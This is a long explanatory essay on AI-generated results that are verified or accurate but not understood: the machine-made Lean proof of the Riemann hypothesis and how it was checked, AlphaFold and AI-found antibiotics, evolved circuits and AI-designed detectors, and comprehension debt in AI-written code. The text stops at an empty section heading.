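Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken could explain why their computer's work proved the four-colour theorem. Nobody can yet do the same for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found with Claude, the company's AI model. He released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of code, with no readable paper. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. But the people who maintain the checking software certified Alpöge's proof as correct in one day.

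### What the hypothesis says

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts out as a sum. Pick a number *s*, raise every whole number to the power *s*, and add up the reciprocals:

ζ(*s*) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

When *s* is 2, the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), a website that an AI model wrote, explains the connection with prime numbers. Leonhard Euler found that multiplying 1/(1 − *p*⁻ˢ) over every prime *p* gives the same total, because each whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The function therefore contains information about how the primes are spread out.

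In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and studied the inputs at which it equals zero. Some of these are the negative even numbers. Riemann conjectured that all the others have a real part of 1/2. If he was right, the error in a standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number never grows much faster than the square root of that number. For a trillion, the square root is a million. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by only 38,263.

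Mathematicians already had strong evidence that the hypothesis was true. According to a June 2026 essay in Boston Review, computers had confirmed it more accurately than anyone has confirmed the physical theories behind modern technology, and this was enough for any commercial purpose. Mathematicians spent 167 years looking for a proof because they wanted to know why the hypothesis was true.

### The four checks

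Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library that volunteers have written and reviewed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) answers all four.

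Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If it doesn't, the code might prove some other theorem. People have to settle this by reading the statement. In Mathlib it takes one line, which states that if ζ(*s*) is zero, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib before the proof existed, so nobody could have written that statement to suit the proof.

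The next question is whether the code compiles. A successful compile rules out missing files and steps that Lean rejects. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without an error.

Code can compile without proving the intended theorem. Somewhere in 17 million lines, an author could redefine the zeta function to make the hypothesis trivially true, or add the hypothesis as an assumption. Buzzard therefore also asked whether the code proves the theorem as stated. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. Sutherland also found that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

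That leaves the possibility that Lean itself is faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof. The bug affected versions up to 4.33.1, the one Sutherland used to compile the Riemann files. But volunteers also ran the Riemann proof through several checkers that other people had written in other programming languages, so a false proof that got past Lean would have had to get past those too. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. One of these checked the Riemann proof in three and a quarter minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof, but published the files so that anyone could repeat the checks.

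These checks leave very little doubt that the theorem is true, but none of them explains why. Someone could run all four and learn nothing about prime numbers except that the hypothesis holds. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that checking a major proof usually takes months. Referees also come to understand the proof in that time, because they can't check an argument they don't follow. With Lean, mathematicians found out whether the proof was correct without doing that work.

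A rival proof, by contrast, was readable but wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 false statements. They also found that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

The length of its code doesn't explain why the Riemann proof is hard to understand. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude took 11 days to write a 13-million-line Lean proof of a theorem that Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Hardly anyone will read that code either, but number theorists can read the human proof. Buzzard, who had been leading a project to formalise the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid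 to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

### Explaining it afterwards

Alpöge at first said that a written version of the proof was more than 250,000 pages long and that publishing such "slop" would be inappropriate. Three days later, Alpöge called the figure a joke and said that they had used the Lean code to make the text as long as possible. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge also guessed that most of the material would prove unnecessary.

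That guess looks right so far. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable version of 300,000 lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran the shorter version through six kernels, and all six accepted it.

People also know roughly where the argument comes from. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge traces the argument to Sergei Stepanov's method for a related problem about equations over number systems with finitely many elements. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution of the equation. A polynomial's degree limits how many zeros it can have, counting repeats, so if each solution uses up several,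 there can't be too many solutions. This is hard to imitate for whole numbers, which have no obvious counterpart to being zero "several times over". Ideas from a simpler setting led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested using about √*X* lifts for the primes up to *X*. A number theorist can see the strategy from this description, but not why it works.

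Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, tried to fill in the rest with a 265-page guide, written with three AI systems and posted two days after the announcement. The guide derives the hypothesis from a single inequality about prime powers. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but proves none of them outright. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account, also with Claude, that lists the steps it still assumes. Hundreds of mathematicians came to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

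Readable accounts like these can mislead, because a written proof and a Lean proof of the same theorem may be different arguments. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying one of OpenAI's results did not match the written one. A guide to the Riemann proof could be clear and persuasive and still not describe what the code does. Bartosz Naskręcki has built a map of the proof that links to the Lean code line by line, which at least lets readers compare the two.

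### Hundreds of results at once

Bastounis and colleagues examined OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. OpenAI announced the solution on 8 September 2026 and released 377 more results in October. Torres cites a report by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine that most of these came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge had guided Claude for months. This difference affects how much others can learn about a proof afterwards. On the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that there was at least a human author to help others digest the proof. Someone who typed one prompt may not be able to give much of that help.

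McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs that OpenAI provided and confirmed that they were internally consistent, but added, "not that I understood any of them". By 12 November, according to Torres, nobody had run Buzzard's verification tests on many of the results.

Anthropic and OpenAI released two more proofs in late November, one each and a few hours apart, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Both were verified in Lean, and both show that two classes of computational problem, VP and VNP, differ, which settles a conjecture from 1979. They show that no method can compute the permanent, a number calculated from a table of numbers, in a manageable time as the table grows. It is still unknown whether this helps with the more famous question of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Unlike the Riemann proof, each came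 with a paper for other researchers to read.

### What happened to the objections of 1976

Appel and Haken used 1,200 hours of computing to prove the four-colour theorem, which is that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. The Boston Review essay describes two objections to the proof. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko thought that accepting it meant changing the meaning of "proof". The mathematician Frank Bonsall said that a proof should give us our own understanding, which it can't do if part of the argument is "hidden away in a box".

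Mathematicians accepted the theorem anyway. Georges Gonthier later wrote a formal proof that let a computer check the whole argument, which dealt with any worry about mistakes. The same thing happened with Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the best way to stack spheres. Its referees gave up after years of trying to verify it, and Hales's team finished a formal proof in 2014. Formalisation didn't answer Bonsall's objection in either case, since it only left more of the argument to the computer.

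The 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem is a weaker precedent for the Riemann proof than it looks. The computer did only the routine case checking in 1976, but the part of the Riemann proof that people can't yet follow includes the main ideas.

### Theorems or understanding

Three months before the Riemann proof, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) warned that a major result might soon have a verified proof that nobody could explain. Tao breaks problem-solving into stages: a proof is generated, verified, written up clearly, digested by other mathematicians into their own work, and eventually put into textbooks in its best form. AI speeds up the early stages most, so Tao expects proofs to pile up waiting for the later stages. Good AI writing may not fix this, because a human author's awkward passages often show readers where the difficulty lies, and a model can remove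 them.

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) presents three new AI-assisted results in order of how well people understand them. It starts with a readable proof about one set of fluid equations and ends with the Riemann proof.

*The fall of the theorem economy*, an April 2026 essay by the mathematician David Bessis, describes a "nuclear scenario" even closer to what happened, in which an AI lab produces a 2-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year. Bessis didn't expect exactly that. The real proof took seven months and was more than eight times as long. Bessis argues that mathematicians really produce understanding, and that theorems were only ever a way to measure it. The measure worked because people could hardly ever prove a hard theorem without inventing new concepts. Now that AI can,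 Bessis expects mathematics to split into a layer that people understand and a layer of "Mathslop", which is known to be correct but which no human has ever understood.

Sanderson (2026) writes in *If math is more than proof* that many mathematicians now believe solving problems and producing proofs were always proxies for the real goal of furthering human understanding. A proof that AI can generate without that understanding is worth less as a proxy.

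A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, which was certain to work if a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge's code proves a broad enough version, so the test is now guaranteed to work, and people can rely on it without knowing why. People can even build on a proof that they don't fully follow. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of other number systems, though the extension still depends on three published theorems.

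Others expect explanations to come later. McBurnett is hopeful because AI has helped with nearly all the shortening and explaining so far. Slides from Lean (2026) also describe a precedent from before the current models, in which a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify a proof by Peter Scholze without fully understanding it. But that team could ask Scholze, who had written the proof and could explain it.

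The Riemann proof will probably get its explanation, because so many people want one. Other results are less certain to get theirs. Bessis describes a company that used AI to formalise a celebrated theorem about packing spheres, producing 200,000 lines of code that nobody could reuse. Volunteers had been working on the same formalisation for years, and once the company had taken the credit, there was little reward for tidying up the code. Tao describes a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős that has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has offered to vouch for. If explaining machine-made proofs depends on volunteers, they will start with the famous ones.

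### New rules for authors

Several proposed remedies would reward explanation more. Sanderson suggests giving academic credit for new and compelling explanations, as mathematicians have long done for proofs. Tao proposes a stricter rule, that a result should not be published unless its authors show they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would count a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

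The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, appeared in June 2026. It grew out of a workshop whose participants ranged from people who avoid AI entirely to people who work with AI companies. Among its 23 recommendations are that mathematicians disclose their use of AI, supply formal proofs where feasible, keep credit and responsibility with humans, and help explain AI-assisted results to the public. The recommendations are not binding, and they came out months before the Riemann proof.

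Journals would also need enough people to judge the papers. Referees are volunteers who get little credit, and Tao expects a flood of AI-generated proofs to overwhelm them, even if the proofs are correct and well written. He thinks journals could use AI to screen submissions for inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent writing, much as they already use software to detect plagiarism, so that experts could spend their time on the papers that pass. But he doesn't believe journals can do without human referees, because other mathematicians also have to accept a result, and neither its authors nor their tools can do that for them.

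## What do scientists learn from predictions they cannot explain?

Biologists have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, because no program can check a claim about a protein against nature. Empirical scientists instead trust a model when it correctly predicts cases it was not trained on. Correct predictions show that the model works for similar cases, but not why it works or where it will fail.

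### Predicting, controlling and explaining

Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from records of earlier ones, without knowing that the Earth's shadow causes them. Edward Jenner could protect people from smallpox in 1796, decades before anyone had shown that germs cause disease. Geologists, by contrast, can explain earthquakes by the movement of the Earth's plates, but they can't say when the next one will strike, let alone stop it.

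Scientists can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing how to control it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle still does not prevent the storm. A model trained on observations may similarly rely on quantities that accompany an outcome without causing it. Its predictions can be excellent without showing scientists what to change.

In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) worries that AI will give scientists theories that predict experiments very accurately but no human can understand. He compares these theories to chess engines, whose moves grandmasters trust because the engines win. The comparison probably understates the problem, since scientists often apply a theory under new conditions, while the rules of chess stay the same.

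### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. DeepMind trained the second version, AlphaFold 2, on about 170,000 shapes that biologists had found by experiment.

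AlphaFold 2 also compares the protein with related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one has to fit a change at the other. The model outputs three-dimensional coordinates for the atoms and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. It separately estimates how far off the position of one part might be relative to another.

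The best-known test of accuracy is CASP, a contest held every two years. Its organisers collect protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, and entrants predict them from the amino acid sequences alone. The main score is the percentage of amino acids placed within a set distance of their true positions, averaged over four distances from one to eight ten-billionths of a metre. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and the organisers considered anything above about 90 comparable to an experimental result.

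Predicting a protein's final shape does not explain how the protein folds into it. The biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a chain trying every possible shape would need longer than the age of the universe, yet many proteins fold in under a second. In 2022 Carlos Outeiral and colleagues at Oxford tested whether AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs had learned anything about the route a protein takes to its final shape, by comparing the programs' intermediate shapes with experiments on real folding. The programs captured some information about the route, but simple features such as the length of the chain predicted the route better.

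AlphaFold 2 can also miss the effect of a small mutation, predicting nearly the same shape for a protein that no longer folds properly. It has therefore taught biologists a great deal about the shapes of proteins but much less about how they fold. The shapes can still help explain other things, such as why a drug binds to one protein and not another.

### Antibiotics

Antibiotic researchers have obtained some reasons from a model as well as predictions. In the earlier study, published in 2020, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules to predict which ones stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics*. They then used the network to score molecules from several chemical libraries, and picked high-scoring candidates that they could obtain and whose structures looked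 promising.

One of these was a compound that other researchers had studied as a possible diabetes drug. Stokes and colleagues named it halicin. It stopped *E. coli* from growing and successfully treated mice infected with two other dangerous bacteria, one a strain resistant to all the usual drugs. *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* reports that the team also screened 107 million molecules from a larger database and found eight more that worked against bacteria.

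The network gave each molecule a score but no reason, so Stokes and colleagues had to work out in the laboratory how halicin kills bacteria. They found that it destroys the difference in acidity that bacteria maintain across their membranes, but they still did not know why the network had picked it.

In a study published in *Nature*, Felix Wong and colleagues also tried to learn why their neural networks made the predictions they did. *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* reports that they tested 39,312 compounds for antibiotic activity and for harm to human cells, then used groups of neural networks to predict both for 12,076,365 more. For the most promising molecules, they cut away atoms to find the smallest fragment that the networks still scored highly. A fragment shared by many high-scoring molecules might define a new class of antibiotic.

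Chemists can test that idea without looking inside the networks. Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds, and those that worked were more common in the classes the fragments had identified. One class reduced infections in mice with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* notes that only a few new antibiotics from novel classes have appeared in forty years, so a reason that points to a whole class is more useful than a single active compound. But a fragment explains only why the networks gave a molecule a high score, and chemists need further experiments to learn what the fragment does to a bacterium.

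### Models of the brain

Neuroscientists are arguing about whether accurate predictions will lead to explanations. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or started building large models of human or mouse brains in 2026. The teams train neural networks on vast amounts of brain data and expect the predictions to keep improving as the data grow. In November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works.

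A network that is as hard to understand as a brain can still help researchers, because they can switch off any part of it, restore it and repeat the experiment a million times, which they can't do with a person. They would still need to check their findings in real brains, since two systems can produce the same activity by different means. Guest, Martin and van Rooij (2026) argue in *On Models, Prediction, and Scientific Roles Thereof* that fitting a model to data misses much of the model's purpose, which is to connect the data with a theory.

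### When the answer key is wrong

Scientists usually check a model's answers against answers they already trust. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that the trusted answers may need checking too. It collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. For many of them, physicists changed some details of a calculation in one of their own recent papers so that nobody could look up the answer. Most answers were numbers that were hard to guess and easy to grade.

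The best of the five AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web, at an average cost of under $3 each. Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but subtle errors in the experts' solutions came to light when they consulted the experts who had set those problems. After the experts corrected their solutions, Astra's answer was right in every one of those cases.

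This makes human checking harder. A physicist whose answer differs from the model's can no longer assume that the model is wrong, and finding out whether it is may take longer than the original calculation did. Comparing answers also misses any mistake that the expert and the model share, because nobody has a reason to look again when the answers agree. Shared mistakes could become more common as experts use AI for their own work, which some of the people who contributed problems had done.

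The errors that remain may also be harder to see. Two of the weaker agents applied formulas for five-dimensional spacetime to a problem in four dimensions, which an expert would notice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer and subtler mistakes. In one problem, it took its starting data from a relevant paper instead of the question.

The experts in this test could still settle the disagreements because they knew the calculations well enough to find their own errors. Physicists often learn to do this by working through similar calculations as students. Chandra and colleagues think some of the problems would once have made good first research projects, but that supervisors should now assign them only as exercises. If students skip the exercises, the next generation may be less able to tell which answer is right.

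### Working backward to an explanation

The only problem that no agent solved required working backward from a given curve to an equation that would produce it. This failure shows little about AI in general, since the expected answer depended partly on a loose reading of the question. But scientists often have to work backward in much the same way to explain their data.

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, König and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning about the world by analysing a trained model as a whole instead of weight by weight. One way to do this is *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits, built from operations such as addition and multiplication. Researchers can fit the formula to a trained network's behaviour instead of to the raw data.

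In 2022, Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from a network trained on thirty years of movements of the Sun, the planets and their large moons. They designed one part of the network to calculate the force between each pair of bodies, then ran symbolic regression on that part to get the formula. But they had built two of Newton's laws of motion into the network beforehand and knew what the right answer looked like, and a biologist studying a cell may have neither advantage.

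Wahl, Schenk and colleagues note in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) that symbolic regression usually handles only fairly simple formulas. In their method, ModelSMC, a language model writes whole scientific models as programs, some of them hundreds of lines long. The researchers run each program, estimate how probable the real measurements would be if it were correct, and keep more copies of the better ones. The language model then revises the programs, and the process repeats. In Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), three of the researchers, Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, discuss how AI is changing the way scientists build and interpret models.

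In one experiment, Wahl and colleagues took a published model of how the kidney regulates potassium and replaced its description of the hormone aldosterone with a constant. ModelSMC had to work out the missing description from measurements taken on four diets at five points in time. In every run it favoured formulas close to the original one. But the original modellers had chosen that formula because it fitted the data and hadn't derived it from biology, so the formulas ModelSMC found were readable but not yet a full explanation.

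In another experiment, ModelSMC searched for improvements to a standard model of how neurons fire, using ten recordings from real cells. In nine of ten runs, a slow potassium current ranked first among the additions. Physiologists already knew that many neurons have such a current, so the idea may well have been in the language model's training data. Chandra and colleagues suspect that leading models have memorised much of the physics literature, because the models did almost as well without web access. Wahl and colleagues leave open whether their method will find new mechanisms or mainly rediscover known ones.

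ModelSMC also provides a 2026 example of researchers using AI results that they can't explain. Wahl and colleagues chose between human-readable programs by estimating how well each one fitted the data. For these estimates they relied on TabPFN, a neural network that other researchers had already trained and whose workings nobody can read.

An explanation extracted from a network can also be an illusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper reports that common methods for explaining neural networks can likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Wong's fragments are more convincing because they led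 to correct predictions about real bacteria.

### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They described three illusions. Scientists may think they understand something better than they do because a model predicts it well, a version of the illusion of explanatory depth. They may believe they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI can test. And they may treat AI as objective, although it reflects the choices of the people who built it and the data they used.

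Messeri and Crockett offered an argument rather than experimental results, but there is some evidence for the narrowing they feared. Heidari and Mohseni cite a 2026 study by Hao and colleagues, which found that scientists who used AI had more impact individually, while science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. This finding is a correlation, and the study didn't measure whether anyone overestimates their own understanding. Future systems might also narrow research less if researchers deliberately vary the methods.

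Others think prediction is enough for many purposes. If AI could find a cure years sooner, people would die while scientists waited for an explanation. The philosopher Ortmann argues that scientists can depend on an AI system once they establish that it is reliable, just as they depend on colleagues whose work they can't check. Heidari and Mohseni reply that a colleague can answer questions, whereas perhaps no one can answer questions about an AI result. Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer go further in *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), treating understanding as a goal of science even if machines solve all its practical problems.

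The case for relying on a prediction is strongest when scientists can easily test it before using it. When Stokes's network was wrong about a molecule, the team lost a little time in the laboratory. A wrong prediction about how a new drug will affect a patient's heart could do far more harm, and a long record of correct predictions about other drugs may not be a reliable guide if this one works differently.

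### Verified or understood

Heidari and Mohseni would let people use a finding before anyone understands it, as long as the scientific record shows that it isn't yet understood. The first of their four rules is that papers must state whether anyone can explain an AI-found result. Anyone who later bases an argument on an unexplained finding must also say that it is unexplained, so that it doesn't come to look understood just because many people cite it. They want funders to pay for the work of explaining such findings and institutions to give credit for it. That work should start with findings whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that affect decisions about what research is for.

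Reviewers could enforce the labels fairly easily by asking authors who say they understand a result to explain it. Deciding what a label applies to is harder. Scientists can explain how halicin affects bacteria but not why the network selected it, so authors should probably label the two separately. DeepMind has released more than 200 million structures predicted by AlphaFold, but most don't qualify as verified because biologists have checked only a small fraction of them by experiment. AlphaFold's success in CASP shows that it is usually accurate, but a biologist who builds on a particular structure still has to consider whether that one is right.

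Heidari and Mohseni also allow an exception for emergencies, in which researchers could skip understanding and delegate even the interpretation of results to AI. The stakes would have to be exceptional, and the people affected, or their representatives, would have to agree through a democratic process. The researchers would have to disclose what they had skipped and prioritize explaining the results afterwards. In a fast-moving epidemic, democratic agreement might be the hardest of these conditions to meet in time.

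## Why are machine-made designs and software hard to explain?

Engineers usually design systems they can reason about. They break a system into parts, limit how the parts can affect each other, and treat each finished part as a single unit in something larger. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), by Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex, describes this strategy and reports an experiment that did not use it.

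An optimisation program can produce a design without reasoning about how it works, by trying variations, scoring them and keeping the ones that score well. If the score measures only performance, nothing favours separate parts with limited interactions. The program will use any interaction that raises the score, whether it is simple or too complex for a person to calculate.

### Thompson's circuit

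Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell apart two electrical signals, one repeating 1,000 times a second and the other 10,000 times. It had to output a steady 5 volts for one signal and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the signals would have made this easy, but Thompson didn't provide one. The circuit could use only a 10-by-10 corner of a reconfigurable chip's 64-by-64 grid of cells. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the signals repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

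A string of 1,800 bits set what each of the 100 cells did and how they connected. Thompson's program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, tested the resulting circuit with ten half-second bursts of the two signals, and scored it on how much its average output differed from one signal to the other. It then bred the next 50 strings, mostly from the high scorers, with a few random changes. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations the best one mostly copied its input to its output, and by about generation 4,100 it worked without a visible flaw. The run took two to three weeks.

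To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values and kept every change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were necessary, and some of those had no wired path to the circuit's output. Fixing the output of one of them badly degraded the circuit, even though that output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells might affect their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields, but didn't establish which. The chip's makers had intended its cells to act as logic gates, which are either on or off, and digital designers avoid connecting them in ways that make them behave otherwise. The program had no such restriction, and it scored circuits on a real chip, so it could use any of the chip's physical behaviour.

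The circuit worked perfectly across the 10 °C range that the chip had experienced during the run. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and, on a cool evening, chilled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures the output began to flicker. The circuit could keep time only by the physical properties of its components, so temperature was predictably going to affect it, but finding out how much took an experiment.

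Thompson also suspected that the circuit would fail on another chip of the same model, because no two chips are exactly alike. The paper reports only a milder test, in which the circuits were moved to a different region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score there, and another hundred generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Thompson planned to make future circuits sturdier by scoring them on about ten chips at once, held at different temperatures. That would favour circuits that work in more conditions, whether or not people could understand them.

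### Wireless chips and gravitational-wave detectors

In 2024 a group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University used AI to design wireless chips, which combine ordinary circuits with structures such as antennas and signal splitters. A neural network predicted how a candidate structure would behave, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the candidates to find better ones. The designs have shapes that look random, but the handful the group built worked. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said, according to The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*.

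That is an expert's impression, not a test result. The physics of such chips is well known, and an engineer can simulate one to see what it will do. But the engineer doesn't know what each piece does, and knowing that would help in adapting the design by hand or finding a fault. This work is set to become more automated. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a $10 million project with government and industry, also led by Sengupta.

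Physicists have managed to explain some AI-designed detectors for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time from events such as colliding black holes. The LIGO detectors split a laser beam between two arms, each four kilometres long, and compare the light that comes back. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) simulated a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters with hundreds of adjustable settings. Different settings turn the grid into different detectors, including LIGO's. A program called Urania searched for the settings that gave the greatest sensitivity.

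It found 50 designs that beat Voyager, a proposed successor to the current LIGO detectors. Krenn and colleagues had first tuned Voyager's settings as well as they could, so a design could beat it only by having a better layout. The best design for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge was on average about four times as sensitive as Voyager.

The physicists had to define the score carefully. They calculated sensitivity at 100 frequencies because the search often produced pathological designs when they used fewer. They also penalized designs that put unreasonable amounts of laser power through a component, since the program could otherwise have reached a high score with a detector that nobody could build.

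Krenn and colleagues then studied several of the best designs and found that most shared an unusual layout, in which each arm has its own laser. LIGO instead splits the beam of a single laser between its arms. If the two lasers are exactly out of step and a mirror closes one of the two exits, the laser light cancels at the other exit while the gravitational-wave signal adds up. One design needs only two 36-watt lasers, compared with Voyager's single 152-watt laser. Other physicists can now use this idea in their own detectors. Krenn and colleagues published all 50 designs so that people could look for more ideas like it.

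These designs were probably easier to explain than Thompson's circuit because physicists already had a name and a theory for every component. Some of the important interactions in Thompson's circuit didn't appear on its wiring diagram. Urania also removed components that made no difference to sensitivity, which left less to explain. Engineers can therefore make an optimised design easier to understand by limiting what it can use and simplifying it afterwards, though the limits may rule out some of the best-performing designs. Designing in simulation imposes one such limit, because a program can't exploit an effect that the simulator leaves out.

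### Comprehension debt

AI-written software is hard to explain for a different reason, which is that nobody may have read it. A competent programmer can usually follow any few lines, because language models learn from code that people wrote and use familiar functions, variable names and comments. But asking a model for a program lets people skip learning how it works, which they would have done while writing it themselves.

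Programmers have begun to use the term *comprehension debt* for code in use that no one on the team can explain. It is called a debt because the time saved now has to be spent later, when somebody needs to fix or extend the code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, note that a related term, cognitive debt, is still loosely defined. Some researchers use it for a team's loss of shared understanding and others for the decline of a person's own skills.

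Oertel and colleagues tested how well people understand code they wrote with a language model's help. They had 35 students, academics and software developers write one short Java program alone and another with a model. For a third program, the participants only read a description. The experimenter then planted errors in all three programs and, without advance warning, asked the participants to find them. On average, they found 88.5% of the errors in the code they wrote alone, 80% in the code they wrote with the model, and 66.9% in the code they had never seen.

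Participants finished programming about ten minutes sooner with the model, and later spent only half a minute longer looking for errors. But each program was a single short routine, and they looked for the errors in the same session. The extra time could be much greater for a large system a year later. "That's a problem for my future self," one participant told the researchers, after he or she had stopped checking the model's code once it passed the tests.

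Programmers appear to understand their code less when AI does more of the work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half had a coding agent that edited their files directly, and the rest had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished faster and their games worked better, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features without the agent. The agent users did slightly better at this because they started from better code. They did worse once the researchers adjusted for that advantage, but they still preferred the agent.

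Some experiments have found less of an effect. Oertel and colleagues cite a 21-person experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension between people who programmed with AI and those who programmed without it. In another small study, by Qiao and colleagues, people who frequently checked the AI's work understood the code better.

Programmers also feel less responsible for such code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used ChatGPT considered 44.6% of the code they submitted to be their own, compared with 80.8% for students who had worked without AI. These figures measure feeling rather than knowledge, but the two may be connected. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) valued owning their code partly because they believed knowing it deeply helped them fix failures faster.

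### Fewer human readers

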